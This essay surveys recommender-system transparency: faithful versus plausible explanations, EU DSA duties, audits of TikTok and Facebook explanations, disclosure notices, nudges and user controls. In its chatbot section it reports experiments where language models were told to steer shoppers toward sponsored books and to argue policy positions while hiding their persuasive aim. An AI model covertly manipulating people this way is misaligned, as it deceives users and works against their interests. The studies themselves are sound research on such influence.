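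Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately conveys a true understanding without hiding important details. An explanation can also be merely plausible, meaning it sounds right to the reader. "Because you like cycling" is plausible, but it is false if deleting the like would have changed nothing. Weller acknowledges that faithfulness is hard to define precisely and that a more faithful explanation may be harder to understand. A complete account of the opinion's score would list every response the system predicted, so any readable version has to leave things out, though it should at least keep whatever decided the order.

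### Explaining one item or the whole system

The explanations above are local, because they concern one item and one person. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general. The reader of the cyclist post wants a local explanation, while a musician whose songs hardly anyone hears may need a global one.

In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) tried to provide explanations of the second kind. They trained three recommenders on data about films and music, then trained another model to predict what share of users would find each item in their top ten. This model accounted for 83–93% of the variation between items. On the music data, one feature alone accounted for 60–70%, and for two of the three recommenders that feature was popularity. A musician could learn from this that the system favours songs many people already play.

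Some of this accuracy may come from how the researchers built the features. Four of them describe the users who received an item and are set to zero if nobody did, which reveals the outcome for items that reached no one. Varasteh and Burke deny that the method is circular, and popularity, at least, doesn't depend on who received the item. They also warn that local explanations written to persuade tend to focus on an item's content, such as its genre, even if the recommender didn't use that content.

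### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires a global explanation. Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have for changing them. They must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The duty applies to online platforms generally, not only the very large ones (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

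The law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, notes that platforms don't have to describe every parameter or explain individual posts. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) contrasts this with the stricter rule for advertising in Article 26, which requires transparency about each advertisement. A platform must tell a user the main parameters behind an advertisement for a diet plan, but a general statement about the feed is enough for an unpaid video about dieting.

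A general statement about ranking can be true without telling users which of two posts will come first. Suppose a platform states that replies count for more than likes. This is true if a reply counts 1.1 times as much as a like, and the holiday photograph then comes first, with a score of 0.122 against 0.118 for the opinion about cyclists. It is also true if a reply counts ten times as much, but then the opinion comes first by a wide margin.

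The law doesn't say how precise a platform's explanations must be. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Checkbox* that terms such as "most significant" and "plain and intelligible language" remain undefined, so platforms and their auditors have developed their own interpretations.

Reviglio and Fabbri, in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, examined what Instagram and TikTok had published by 2024. Instagram had a separate explanatory card for each of its recommenders, with enough detail for users to understand how their behaviour could change what they saw. TikTok described its parameters in its Help Centre. Both companies' terms and conditions linked to these explanations instead of including them, which Reviglio and Fabbri think may not comply with Article 27. A help page may well be more useful to users, though, since few people read the terms.

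### Audits of platforms' explanations

Outsiders usually can't see why a system ranked an item highly, but they can check the system's explanation against something they know for certain, such as the history of an account they control.

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) examined a page where Google listed the interests it had inferred about each user. One group of automated browsers visited websites about substance abuse while another group waited. Afterwards, only the first group saw advertisements for a rehabilitation service, yet Google's page showed no difference between the groups. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google or an advertiser had used the visits, so Google may not have been hiding an inference of its own. Either way, a person who checked the page wouldn't have learned why the advertisements appeared.

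TikTok later added a "Why this video?" button. According to Social Media Today, TikTok gave a couple of reasons and noted that the actual reasons "may include" them. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts to collect these explanations and compared them with each account's activity. TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". It gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended, although that account had never commented on anything.

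That explanation is unfaithful even with the words "may include", because a comment that nobody made can't have influenced the feed. The true share of unfaithful explanations for that account could be higher than 34%, since this kind of audit detects only reasons that contradict the account's behaviour. For example, a video may be popular in the user's country but have been recommended for some other reason.

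Facebook advertisements have a similar feature, "Why am I seeing this ad?" In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 advertisements and their explanations from 201 users for *Why am I Still Seeing This*. Advertisements for local services and events were a good test because their explanations should mention either where the user lives or something the user did. But 67% of the explanations for local advertisements gave only generic reasons, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. Another 17% mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned some activity, such as visiting the advertiser's website.

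Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta's automated targeting is responsible. Advertisers used to specify the audience they wanted, and the explanation could repeat their choice. They can now leave the choice to Meta's system, which uses people's past behaviour to find likely customers. If a dentist in Ohio does this, the explanation "Adults in the United States" may accurately describe the dentist's instructions, but it doesn't explain why Meta's system picked a particular woman two streets away.

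The researchers could not tell which advertisements used automated targeting, so this remains a hypothesis. It also can't be the only reason, because a 2018 study by Andreou and colleagues, which they cite, found that Facebook's explanations were not fully transparent some years before Meta introduced the current tools.

Companies may have since changed the features that all these audits describe. Solarova and colleagues report that explanations researchers had studied on TikTok later disappeared. The ranking behind an explanation changes too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated older experiments in early 2025 and found that watching a video had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas Boeker and Urman had found that following an account did. An explanation of the feed that was accurate during the first experiments might have needed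 rewriting by the time they were repeated.

Mosnar and colleagues also found signs that TikTok's recommender sometimes ignored likes and follows by automated accounts. This could mislead an audit that checks whether explanations mention everything an account has done. It doesn't weaken the finding about comments, because that account had made none.

### What explanations do to users

Explanations are supposed to help people understand a recommendation, and perhaps to trust the system more. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, tested explanations written by a language model for a film recommender that was unusually easy to interpret. The recommender learned five types of viewer, each with a predicted rating from 1 to 5 for every film, and treated each real person as a mixture of these types:

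predicted rating = sum of (person's share of a type × that type's rating of the film)

Suppose someone is 50% a lover of epics, 30% a thrill seeker and 20% a fan of psychological films, and these types would rate a film 4.6, 4.0 and 3.5. The predicted rating is the weighted average, 2.3 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 4.2. The language model turned the lists of ratings into short descriptions of the five types, then explained each recommendation in one or two sentences.

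The participants were 326 students and staff at a Belgian university, who had each rated ten films beforehand. One group received three recommendations without reasons. The other groups received reasons based on the viewer types, on films the person had liked, or on both. The reasons based on liked films were unfaithful, because the recommender doesn't compare a new film directly with earlier favourites.

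Participants nevertheless rated the unfaithful reasons slightly higher than those based on viewer types for helping them understand why they had been offered the film and, broadly, how the system worked. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for every kind of explanation. Participants were less satisfied with reasons that combined the two approaches than with either kind alone, and some couldn't see how the films mentioned were connected.

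The comparison was a little unfair to the faithful explanations. The researchers had told the language model not to mention the mixture of types, so it produced sentences such as one recommending *Forrest Gump* for its "epic and emotional story". Many participants complained that such reasons were vague or could apply to anyone. They were comparing a vague reason drawn from the real calculation with a specific one drawn from something else. (Neither kind mentioned that the recommender chose partly at random among up to 20 films with high predicted ratings. For someone wondering why they got this film rather than another, chance was part of the answer.)

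The study measured whether people felt they understood, not whether they actually did. Weller mentions a better test, proposed by other researchers, in which people try to predict what the system will do with a given input. Someone who believed the reasons based on liked films might feel well informed but do badly on this test.

Manderlier and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how much people liked the recommended films, even compared with no explanation. They suggest that explanations may still make people more willing to watch a film. But they didn't ask the group without explanations about this, so there is no baseline for the other groups' answers.

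Manderlier and colleagues cite a review of 97 user studies, which found that explanations from AI systems generally improve people's sense of understanding but have inconsistent effects on trust. They also cite an experiment in which adolescents trusted educational recommendations more when they came with an explanation of any kind. This is worrying if unfaithful explanations increase trust as much as faithful ones do.

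In *Understanding the "Why"* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), 120 people judged descriptions of the explanations offered by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. They were generally satisfied with the explanations, but many doubted that the companies fully disclosed how their algorithms work. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and this knowledge affected ratings more than the platform or style of explanation did. Alam and colleagues conclude that better design alone won't make platforms transparent, because users also need the knowledge to interpret what they read. However, the situations were invented, so even the most knowledgeable participants couldn't check whether an explanation was true. The TikTok audit suggests that some of the participants' doubts about disclosure were reasonable.

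### Reasons with no content

Weller cites a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier to make a few copies. When they asked to use the machine without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When they added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. But 93% also agreed when the researchers said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. Hearing a reason seems to have mattered far more than what the reason was.

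Weller worries that companies could use empty explanations in the same way, to soothe users. "This video is popular in your country" is nearly empty. If every explanation includes it, users can't learn from it why they saw this video instead of another popular one.

The photocopier experiment is weak evidence about recommenders, though. Letting a stranger make a few copies is a small favour, and people might examine a reason more carefully before spending two hours on a film or €42 on a kettle. With that experiment in mind, Manderlier and colleagues tested whether explanations made people like films more, and found no such effect. They measured opinions rather than what people went on to watch, so explanations could still affect whether people follow recommendations.

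A true explanation can also be used to persuade. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When a shop explains a recommendation to win a click, the shopper is the audience, but the shop may be the beneficiary. The shop can pick whichever true reason sells best. The kettle shop from the earlier example could put its most profitable kettle first and explain that 2,000 customers had reviewed it favourably. If reviews did count towards the ranking, the explanation would be true, but the shopper still wouldn't know about the profit margin.

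The film study shows how easily explanation mixes with persuasion. The researchers instructed the language model to justify the recommendation and also to spark curiosity, with "measured enthusiasm". A company could give the same instructions and call the result transparency, although it would read like an advertisement.

### What published code adds

If a company publishes the code it actually runs, outsiders can check its account of its ranking against that code. How much they can learn depends on what is published with the code. In the table, "scoring weights" are the values a company gives to likes, replies and other responses, and a "trained model" is the code together with the numbers learned from users' behaviour.

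| What outsiders have | What they can learn | What they still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | Which responses the system predicts and how it combines them | How much each response counts |
| Code and scoring weights | Which responses the company values most | How likely anyone is to respond to a post |
| Trained model and scoring weights | How the ranking treats invented users and posts | Why a real person saw a particular post |
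| All of these, plus the person's data and the candidate posts | Why one post ranked above another for that person | Whether the ranking was good for them |

Twitter's 2023 release reached the second row of the table. A general statement might have told users that replies counted for more than likes, but they probably would not have guessed how much more.

Someone with only the code and scoring weights still couldn't tell why the opinion about cyclists came first for a particular reader. They would know that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but not that the system estimated a 0.08 chance that she would reply. The transformer in X's 2026 code can't make useful predictions before training, and the same code trained on two different sets of users could rank the same posts in opposite orders. Weller points out more generally that a machine learning system consists of both algorithms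 and data, and that access to only one may reveal little.

If outsiders also had the trained model, they could run the kind of test described earlier by inventing two users, one who argues about parking and one who doesn't, and comparing the model's predictions for them. They could also look for patterns that no company would disclose in its terms and conditions, such as a tendency to show sadder videos to people who watch late at night. To explain a real person's feed, they would still need that person's history and the posts the system was choosing from.

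Publishing all of this would create new problems. Weller warns that full openness makes a system easier to game and can conflict with the privacy of the people whose data it uses. Spammers could test their posts on the trained model until they found a version that ranked well, and a user's published history could expose an illness or an affair. A company could avoid these problems by publishing nothing and running the tests itself when a user asks. It could tell her, for example, that the cyclist post would have ranked lower without her arguments about parking. She would get a faithful local explanation, but she would have to trust the company about the result.

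## Does telling people about the influence protect them from it?

The kettle shop could truthfully explain its ranking by mentioning reviews and leaving out its profit margin. If it also told the shopper that it earns more from the kettle it put first, she could take that into account, as she would with a salesperson on commission.

### How a warning is supposed to work

The theory behind such notices comes from research on advertising. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuasion and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as people's understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. A notice should help by reminding people of this knowledge when they need it.

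For a notice to protect a shopper from influence, she has to see it, understand it, connect it with the message she is reading and give that message less weight. The notice adds little if she already assumes what it says, for example that the shop wants to sell her its most profitable kettle.

Research on advertising gives the theory some support. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined the results of 61 papers on disclosing sponsored content. Disclosures increased recognition, persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered people's opinions of the brand and the source. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), which also combined earlier studies, found that results varied considerably. Shoppers can think less of a brand and still buy it, so researchers also need to measure what people choose.

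### Sponsored books in a chatbot shop

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

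Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue and offered five books at a time. There were four versions of the chatbot. One put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In one of these three, they also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored". In another, they told the chatbot to hide its aim.

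| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
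| Persuading chatbot, aim hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Switching from search to chat did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled that share, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

The share of participants who chose sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. The comparison also assumes that the researchers recruited similar people both times, because they ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February. Even a 12-point fall would have left nearly half of the participants choosing sponsored books.

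The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the proportion of those products that were really sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people noticed bias in the persuading chatbot, and 14.6% when it hid its aim. Those who noticed usually named the right products, with average accuracies of 80% and 68% respectively.

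The 35.1% score in the labelled version doesn't establish that two-thirds of people overlooked the word "Sponsored" next to the promoted books. Someone who saw the labels and thought the shop was being honest might have answered that the system wasn't biased, and would have scored zero.

The chatbot's methods may explain why the labels did so little. It praised sponsored books and described the others flatly or with caveats. The flat descriptions and caveats were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, ahead of linking the sponsored book to the person's tastes. The researchers didn't vary the methods separately, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choices. A label on the sponsored book doesn't warn the reader that the chatbot has played down the other four. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which turned the disclosure into another selling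 point.

Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive because the chatbot then personalised its recommendations less and described the other books more fully, so the result doesn't mean that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. It does show that a chatbot can roughly double the rate at which people choose sponsored books while few of them notice.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they evidently learned something from the full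 explanation that they had not learned from those notices.

Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates of keeping the book as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. But the sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched the person's request, so they may have suited people about as well as the others. A real shop that promoted whatever earned it the most might leave customers with worse products. The participants also weren't spending their own money, and each shopped only once.

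### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, but they don't have to tell users what the chatbot is designed to achieve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether that omission matters.

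In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each gave their opinion on one of 60 policy issues before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for a particular position. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

A third of the participants received no notice about the chatbot. Another third saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about what a person had seen, so it couldn't adjust its arguments to the notice.

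| Notice | Average movement towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it. But few people learned anything from it, because at least 98% of every group, including those who received no notice, already knew they had talked to an AI chatbot.

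Showing people the instructions halved the effect. Compared with the label alone, it reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, and the true reduction is probably between 4.4 and 9.3. People who saw the instructions were also more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (by 0.7 points on a 7-point scale). They argued back more and judged the conversation to be more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. The theory of persuasion knowledge predicts this pattern.

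People who saw the notice wrote slightly more messages than those who didn't, so they hadn't ended the conversation sooner. However, everyone had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would leave as soon as they read the notice, as some would in a real campaign. People who had just read that a chatbot was trying to change their minds may also have been reluctant to report that it had succeeded.

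The experiment doesn't show whether people judged the arguments better. A participant who rejected a sound argument because of where it came from counted as less persuaded, just like one who spotted a misleading argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people, and disclosure could hinder that too. Participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

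The researchers suggest that EU rules on political advertising are a better model than an AI label. Those rules require advertisers to identify political ads and their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main reasons they chose each recipient. The rules don't cover chatbots. If a law required companies to disclose their chatbots' aims, someone would also have to check the disclosures, because a company could write a harmless-sounding one and give the chatbot different instructions.

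### Why the results differ

The warning and labels in the bookshop had little effect, while the chatbot's instructions halved persuasion on policy. The difference remains when both results are expressed as proportional reductions. Without the warning and labels, the share of people choosing sponsored books was 41 percentage points above chance, and adding them reduced that excess by about a seventh. Given the uncertainty in the bookshop result, the true reduction could be nearly a third, which is close to the smallest reduction consistent with the policy experiment. However, the two measures are too different for an exact comparison.

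The content of the notices probably explains some of the gap. The bookshop participants knew that the chatbot would promote some products, but not how it would do so or that it would talk down the alternatives. The policy participants read the actual instructions, including the order to hide the goal. That order may have made them warier than the goal itself did, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything together, so they can't separate the effects.

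The tasks also differed in what people could do with a warning. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's argument about housing policy can keep her existing opinion, but a shopper who distrusts its descriptions of five unfamiliar novels still has to choose one and may have little other information. She might also see no reason to resist, since a sponsored thriller can be as enjoyable as any other.

People may also resist more when they have a view to defend. The policy participants had stated their views a few minutes earlier, while few of the readers probably had an opinion about a particular book. But if this were the main reason, showing the instructions should have had more effect on people who opposed the policy from the start. The researchers found no significant difference, although even people with weak opinions had an earlier answer to return to.

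Showing shoppers the bookshop chatbot's full instructions would test these explanations. If many more shoppers then avoided sponsored books, the content of the notice would matter most. If the result barely changed, the task would be a more likely explanation.

### Warnings about targeted political advertisements

A warning can also tell people that someone has used their personal data to choose a message for them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, using real British political advertisements from Facebook. The advertisements were microtargeted, meaning tailored to individuals, in this case by how open they were to new experiences. Targeting a single trait isn't necessarily a weak test, because research described by MIT Sloan found that political advertisements matched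 to several characteristics worked no better than those matched to one.

The researchers recruited people with particularly high or low openness scores and showed each 15 advertisements. Ten matched the person's personality and five didn't. A pop-up covered five of the matching ones until the person closed it. In the later studies, the pop-up began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you." Participants then rated how persuasive each advertisement was on a 5-point scale.

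| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching advertisements | Reduction with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

The warning therefore left most of the advantage in place. Its effect was statistically significant only in the last study, and the researchers consider even that effect too small to matter. They had treated any change of less than 0.126 points as practically zero. That limit is reasonable for a 5-point scale, but in every study it is more than half of the targeting advantage. In the last study, the warning removed more than a third of the advantage, so the evidence that warnings don't eliminate the advantage is much stronger than the evidence that they do nothing.

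The wording may have been part of the problem, because someone who reads that an advertisement suits her style could take this as a recommendation. Carrella and colleagues raise this possibility. Participants also knew that the personality data came from a survey they had filled in, which may have seemed less intrusive than a company inferring it from their clicks. Finally, the researchers asked how persuasive the advertisements were, not whether people had changed their minds, and a person can recognise that a message is well written for people like her and still reject it.

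Training people to spot targeting may work better. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), people who completed a short questionnaire about their own personality became up to 26 percentage points better at identifying advertisements aimed at them. The study measured only whether they could spot the advertisements, and the bookshop experiment shows that people can know about promotion and still follow it.

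### Nudges that people know about

Researchers have also studied what happens when people are told about nudges, especially defaults, which are options that apply unless a person changes them. One example is a video service playing the next episode automatically. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", which implies that telling people about a nudge should weaken its effect.

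Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications and found no sign that telling people about a nudge protects them from it. Announced nudges changed behaviour slightly more than unannounced ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.23. This difference is doubtful because two methods of correcting for unpublished results reduced it to about zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when the researchers used only studies that included a group without any nudge.

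Announcing a nudge may make little difference because many people don't take in the announcement and some notice the nudge without one. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) notes that in several experiments, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had read. In one experiment, 71% of students spotted an unannounced default, and most recognised it as an attempt to influence them. If people who are told about a nudge know almost the same things as people who aren't, both groups will probably behave in the same way.

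The announcement can also persuade people. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparent by choice* that volunteering information about a digital default made people more likely to go along with it. The announcements in some studies explicitly ask people to help the researchers, and Bruns and colleagues think this may have inflated the average effect. A company could benefit in the same way if customers rewarded it for seeming honest.

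People may also keep following a nudge because they agree with its aim. In a hypothetical choice of features for a flat, disclosure reduced the effect of a default that favoured luxury features but not of one that favoured environmentally friendly ones. Disclosure also weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. In these cases, it may have helped people resist only the influence they didn't want. But the evidence is limited, and in at least one exception, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when researchers announced a default that encouraged giving.

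About 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues combined concern defaults, and nearly all come from online or laboratory studies with little at stake. In one of the few field experiments, *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, researchers announced nudges towards healthier food, and Michaelsen reports that the announcements had no detectable effect on what people chose. A default is also much simpler than a feed. People can untick a box once they learn it was already ticked, but they can't work out what a feed would otherwise have shown just from learning that it favours profitable items.

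### When understanding a ranking makes shoppers worse off

Better notices might eventually let people fully understand how a shop ranks its products. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) use a mathematical model to ask whether shoppers would then be better off. The answer depends on how the shop responds, because it can change its ranking once it knows that shoppers will draw conclusions from the order.

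This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. A shop sells a familiar kettle worth 50 points to every shopper and a new, more profitable one worth 100 points to the people it suits and nothing to anyone else. The shop knows whom the new kettle suits, but the shoppers don't. They see one kettle first, and looking at the other takes time and effort equivalent to losing 14 points. A third of shoppers are too busy to look at the second kettle and buy the first one they see. One shopper in five can learn from reviews whether the new kettle suits them, and the rest learn nothing from them.

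If shoppers don't know the ranking rule, the shop does best by always putting the new kettle first. Its position then says nothing about whom it suits. If they do know the rule, the shop can make the position informative:

| New kettle suits | Shoppers who see it first | Average value to a busy shopper | Average value to other shoppers | New kettles sold per 100 shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 in 100, rule unknown | 100 in 100 | 27.0 | 39.5 | 37 |
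| 27 in 100, rule known | 75 in 100 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 69 |
| 12 in 100, rule unknown | 100 in 100 | 12.0 | 37.5 | 35 |
| 12 in 100, rule known | 80 in 100 | 10.0 | 38.8 | 39 |

When the new kettle suits 27 shoppers in 100, the shop shows it first to those 27 and to 48 others. A shopper who sees it first can work out that it has a 27 in 75, or 36%, chance of suiting her, so it is worth 36 points to her on average. The familiar kettle would also be worth 36 points after the effort of looking further, so she has just enough reason to stop looking and buy the new one. Sales of the new kettle nearly double. Shoppers also gain, because the other 25 see the familiar kettle first and get the right product without searching.

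When the new kettle suits only 12 people in 100, the same approach would let the shop put it first for only 33 shoppers. Too few busy people would then buy it, so the shop reverses the signal. It shows the new kettle first to 80 people, none of whom it suits, and the familiar kettle first to the other 20, including all 12 who would prefer the new one. Those who see the familiar kettle first can work out that the new one has a 60% chance of suiting them. That is just enough to make them look further, and most then buy it.

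The busy shoppers are worse off because they buy whichever kettle comes first, and the shop now tends to put the wrong one there. Knowing the rule doesn't help them because they have no time to act on it. Other shoppers gain slightly in this example, but they could lose if reviews were more informative, since the ranking would then be less useful to them. If the new kettle suited at least 36 people in 100, the shop would put it first for everyone whether or not shoppers knew the rule.

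Boleslavsky and colleagues also consider a shop that can add a separate recommendation, such as "this one suits you", whose meaning shoppers fully understand. The shop can then inform shoppers through the recommendation and always rank the new kettle first. When the new kettle suits 27 people in 100, this removes all the benefit shoppers gained from understanding the ranking, because a shopper who learns that the familiar kettle is better for her again has to look for it. When the new kettle suits only 12 in 100, busy shoppers return from 10 points to 12.

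These results depend on strong assumptions. The shop knows exactly whom the new kettle suits, has only two products, and can't change its rule after shoppers have learned it. Shoppers know how common each case is and draw the right conclusion from what they see. The comparison assumes that a shop with a secret ranking gets its preferred outcome, although the model allows other outcomes when the new kettle is fairly likely to suit people. Competition could change the results, because shoppers in the model can't go to another shop.

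Real shoppers would rarely know enough to make these calculations. A platform that lists its main ranking criteria, as the DSA requires, doesn't tell them that first place means a 36% chance of a good match. If shoppers didn't know this, the shop couldn't use its ranking to persuade them in this way, and they wouldn't get the benefits either. But the busy shopper's problem doesn't depend on knowing the exact odds. She needs a ranking that puts a suitable kettle first, or an easy way to choose a different order.

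## Can users steer personalisation or switch it off?

A shopper with no time to study a ranking needs an easy way to change it. Platforms offer several, from a button that rejects one post to a feed that ignores the user's profile. These controls help only if people use them and see different content as a result.

### Feedback buttons and topic settings

YouTube users can mark a video "Not interested" or tell the service to stop recommending its channel. In 2022, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tested these buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers. When a volunteer rejected a video, Mozilla's browser extension sent YouTube one type of feedback, or none if the volunteer was in the control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

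Buttons such as "Not interested" don't record why a user rejected an item. Suppose a woman who has watched 300 cooking videos presses the button on three recipes. She may be tired of cooking, dislike the presenter or have made those dishes already. If the system gave every action equal weight, the three rejections would be about 1% of its evidence about her interest in cooking. The company could count them more heavily, but then rejecting one dull recipe might remove all the cooking videos she would have enjoyed from her recommendations.

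Platforms have since added controls for whole subjects. In 2025, TikTok introduced sliders for broad topics, and Instagram began showing American users the topics it had inferred they liked and letting them type in what they wanted more or less of. Asking for less cooking shows what a user wants much more clearly than rejecting a single recipe. But users may have to choose from topics the system has already picked for them. Fabbri's *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that YouTube's topic tags come from the user's existing personalised suggestions, so they offer little to someone who wants to get away from those suggestions.

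Fabbri also counted the signals and controls that Instagram and TikTok disclosed for their first audits under the DSA. Instagram listed 442 signals and 55 controls, and TikTok listed 170 signals and 22 controls. Most of Instagram's controls were familiar actions such as saving, muting and hiding. Stronger controls, such as a setting for less political content, affected only posts from accounts the person didn't follow.

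The platforms' auditors disagreed about what counts as control. KPMG, which audited TikTok, didn't accept keyword filters as a way to influence the ranking, because they only shrink the pool of videos. Someone who filters out the word "diet" won't see videos labelled with it, but the system ranks everything else as before. EY accepted the controls on Instagram and YouTube, although Fabbri found them only marginally different from TikTok's.

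### When people can't say what they want

Even a good control doesn't help people who don't know what to ask for. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 young adults who used the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Douyin every day. All 12 found their feeds repetitive, and nine wanted something different but couldn't say what. One pointed out that you can't search for a hobby you have never heard of. Eight kept scrolling and hoped for a change. Only three used "not interested", and one of them said that it brought more posts of the same kind.

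Xie and Qi, who work at Xiaohongshu, therefore built a prototype that makes the first suggestion. After the user scrolls through about 20 posts, a button appears. If the user taps it, a language model describes the feed, noting for instance that three-quarters of it is food and fashion but that the user tends to pause on travel posts. The model offers three or four replies to click, such as "less food" or "surprise me", and asks at most one further question. The system then replaces 20–30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes.

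In a laboratory test with 28 people, users of this prototype explored an average of 7.4 content categories, compared with 4.1 for a chatbot that waited for them to start the conversation. The median prototype user typed nothing, while the median chatbot user typed 73 characters. Some of the extra variety comes from the prototype's design, which deliberately mixes in new subjects. A laboratory test also can't show whether people would still tap the button after a month.

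People may also find such remarks about their behaviour intrusive. Nine of the 12 interviewees preferred an assistant that commented only after several minutes of browsing. One said that an assistant that commented sooner would feel like someone looking over their shoulder.

Other people have specific changes in mind. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed sliders that set how much the system relies on five kinds of data, including search history and friends' activity. A separate setting makes the system favour recent or long-term behaviour, so someone who has just finished planning a wedding could use it to reduce the influence of a year of wedding videos. The 19 people who tried the design wanted this kind of influence, but they used a mock-up with no working recommender. As with the weights for personal values described earlier,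 users may leave the sliders alone because that is easier than adjusting them.

### The right to a non-profiled feed

Article 38 of the DSA gives people a stronger control by requiring platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Under the GDPR, profiling means automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. A feed that sorts posts by date doesn't use profiling, and neither does a shop page that shows everyone the bestsellers first.

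A ranking that doesn't use profiling needn't serve the user. If the kettle shop were large enough for Article 38 to apply, it could show every customer its most profitable kettle first and still comply, because the ranking wouldn't use anyone's profile.

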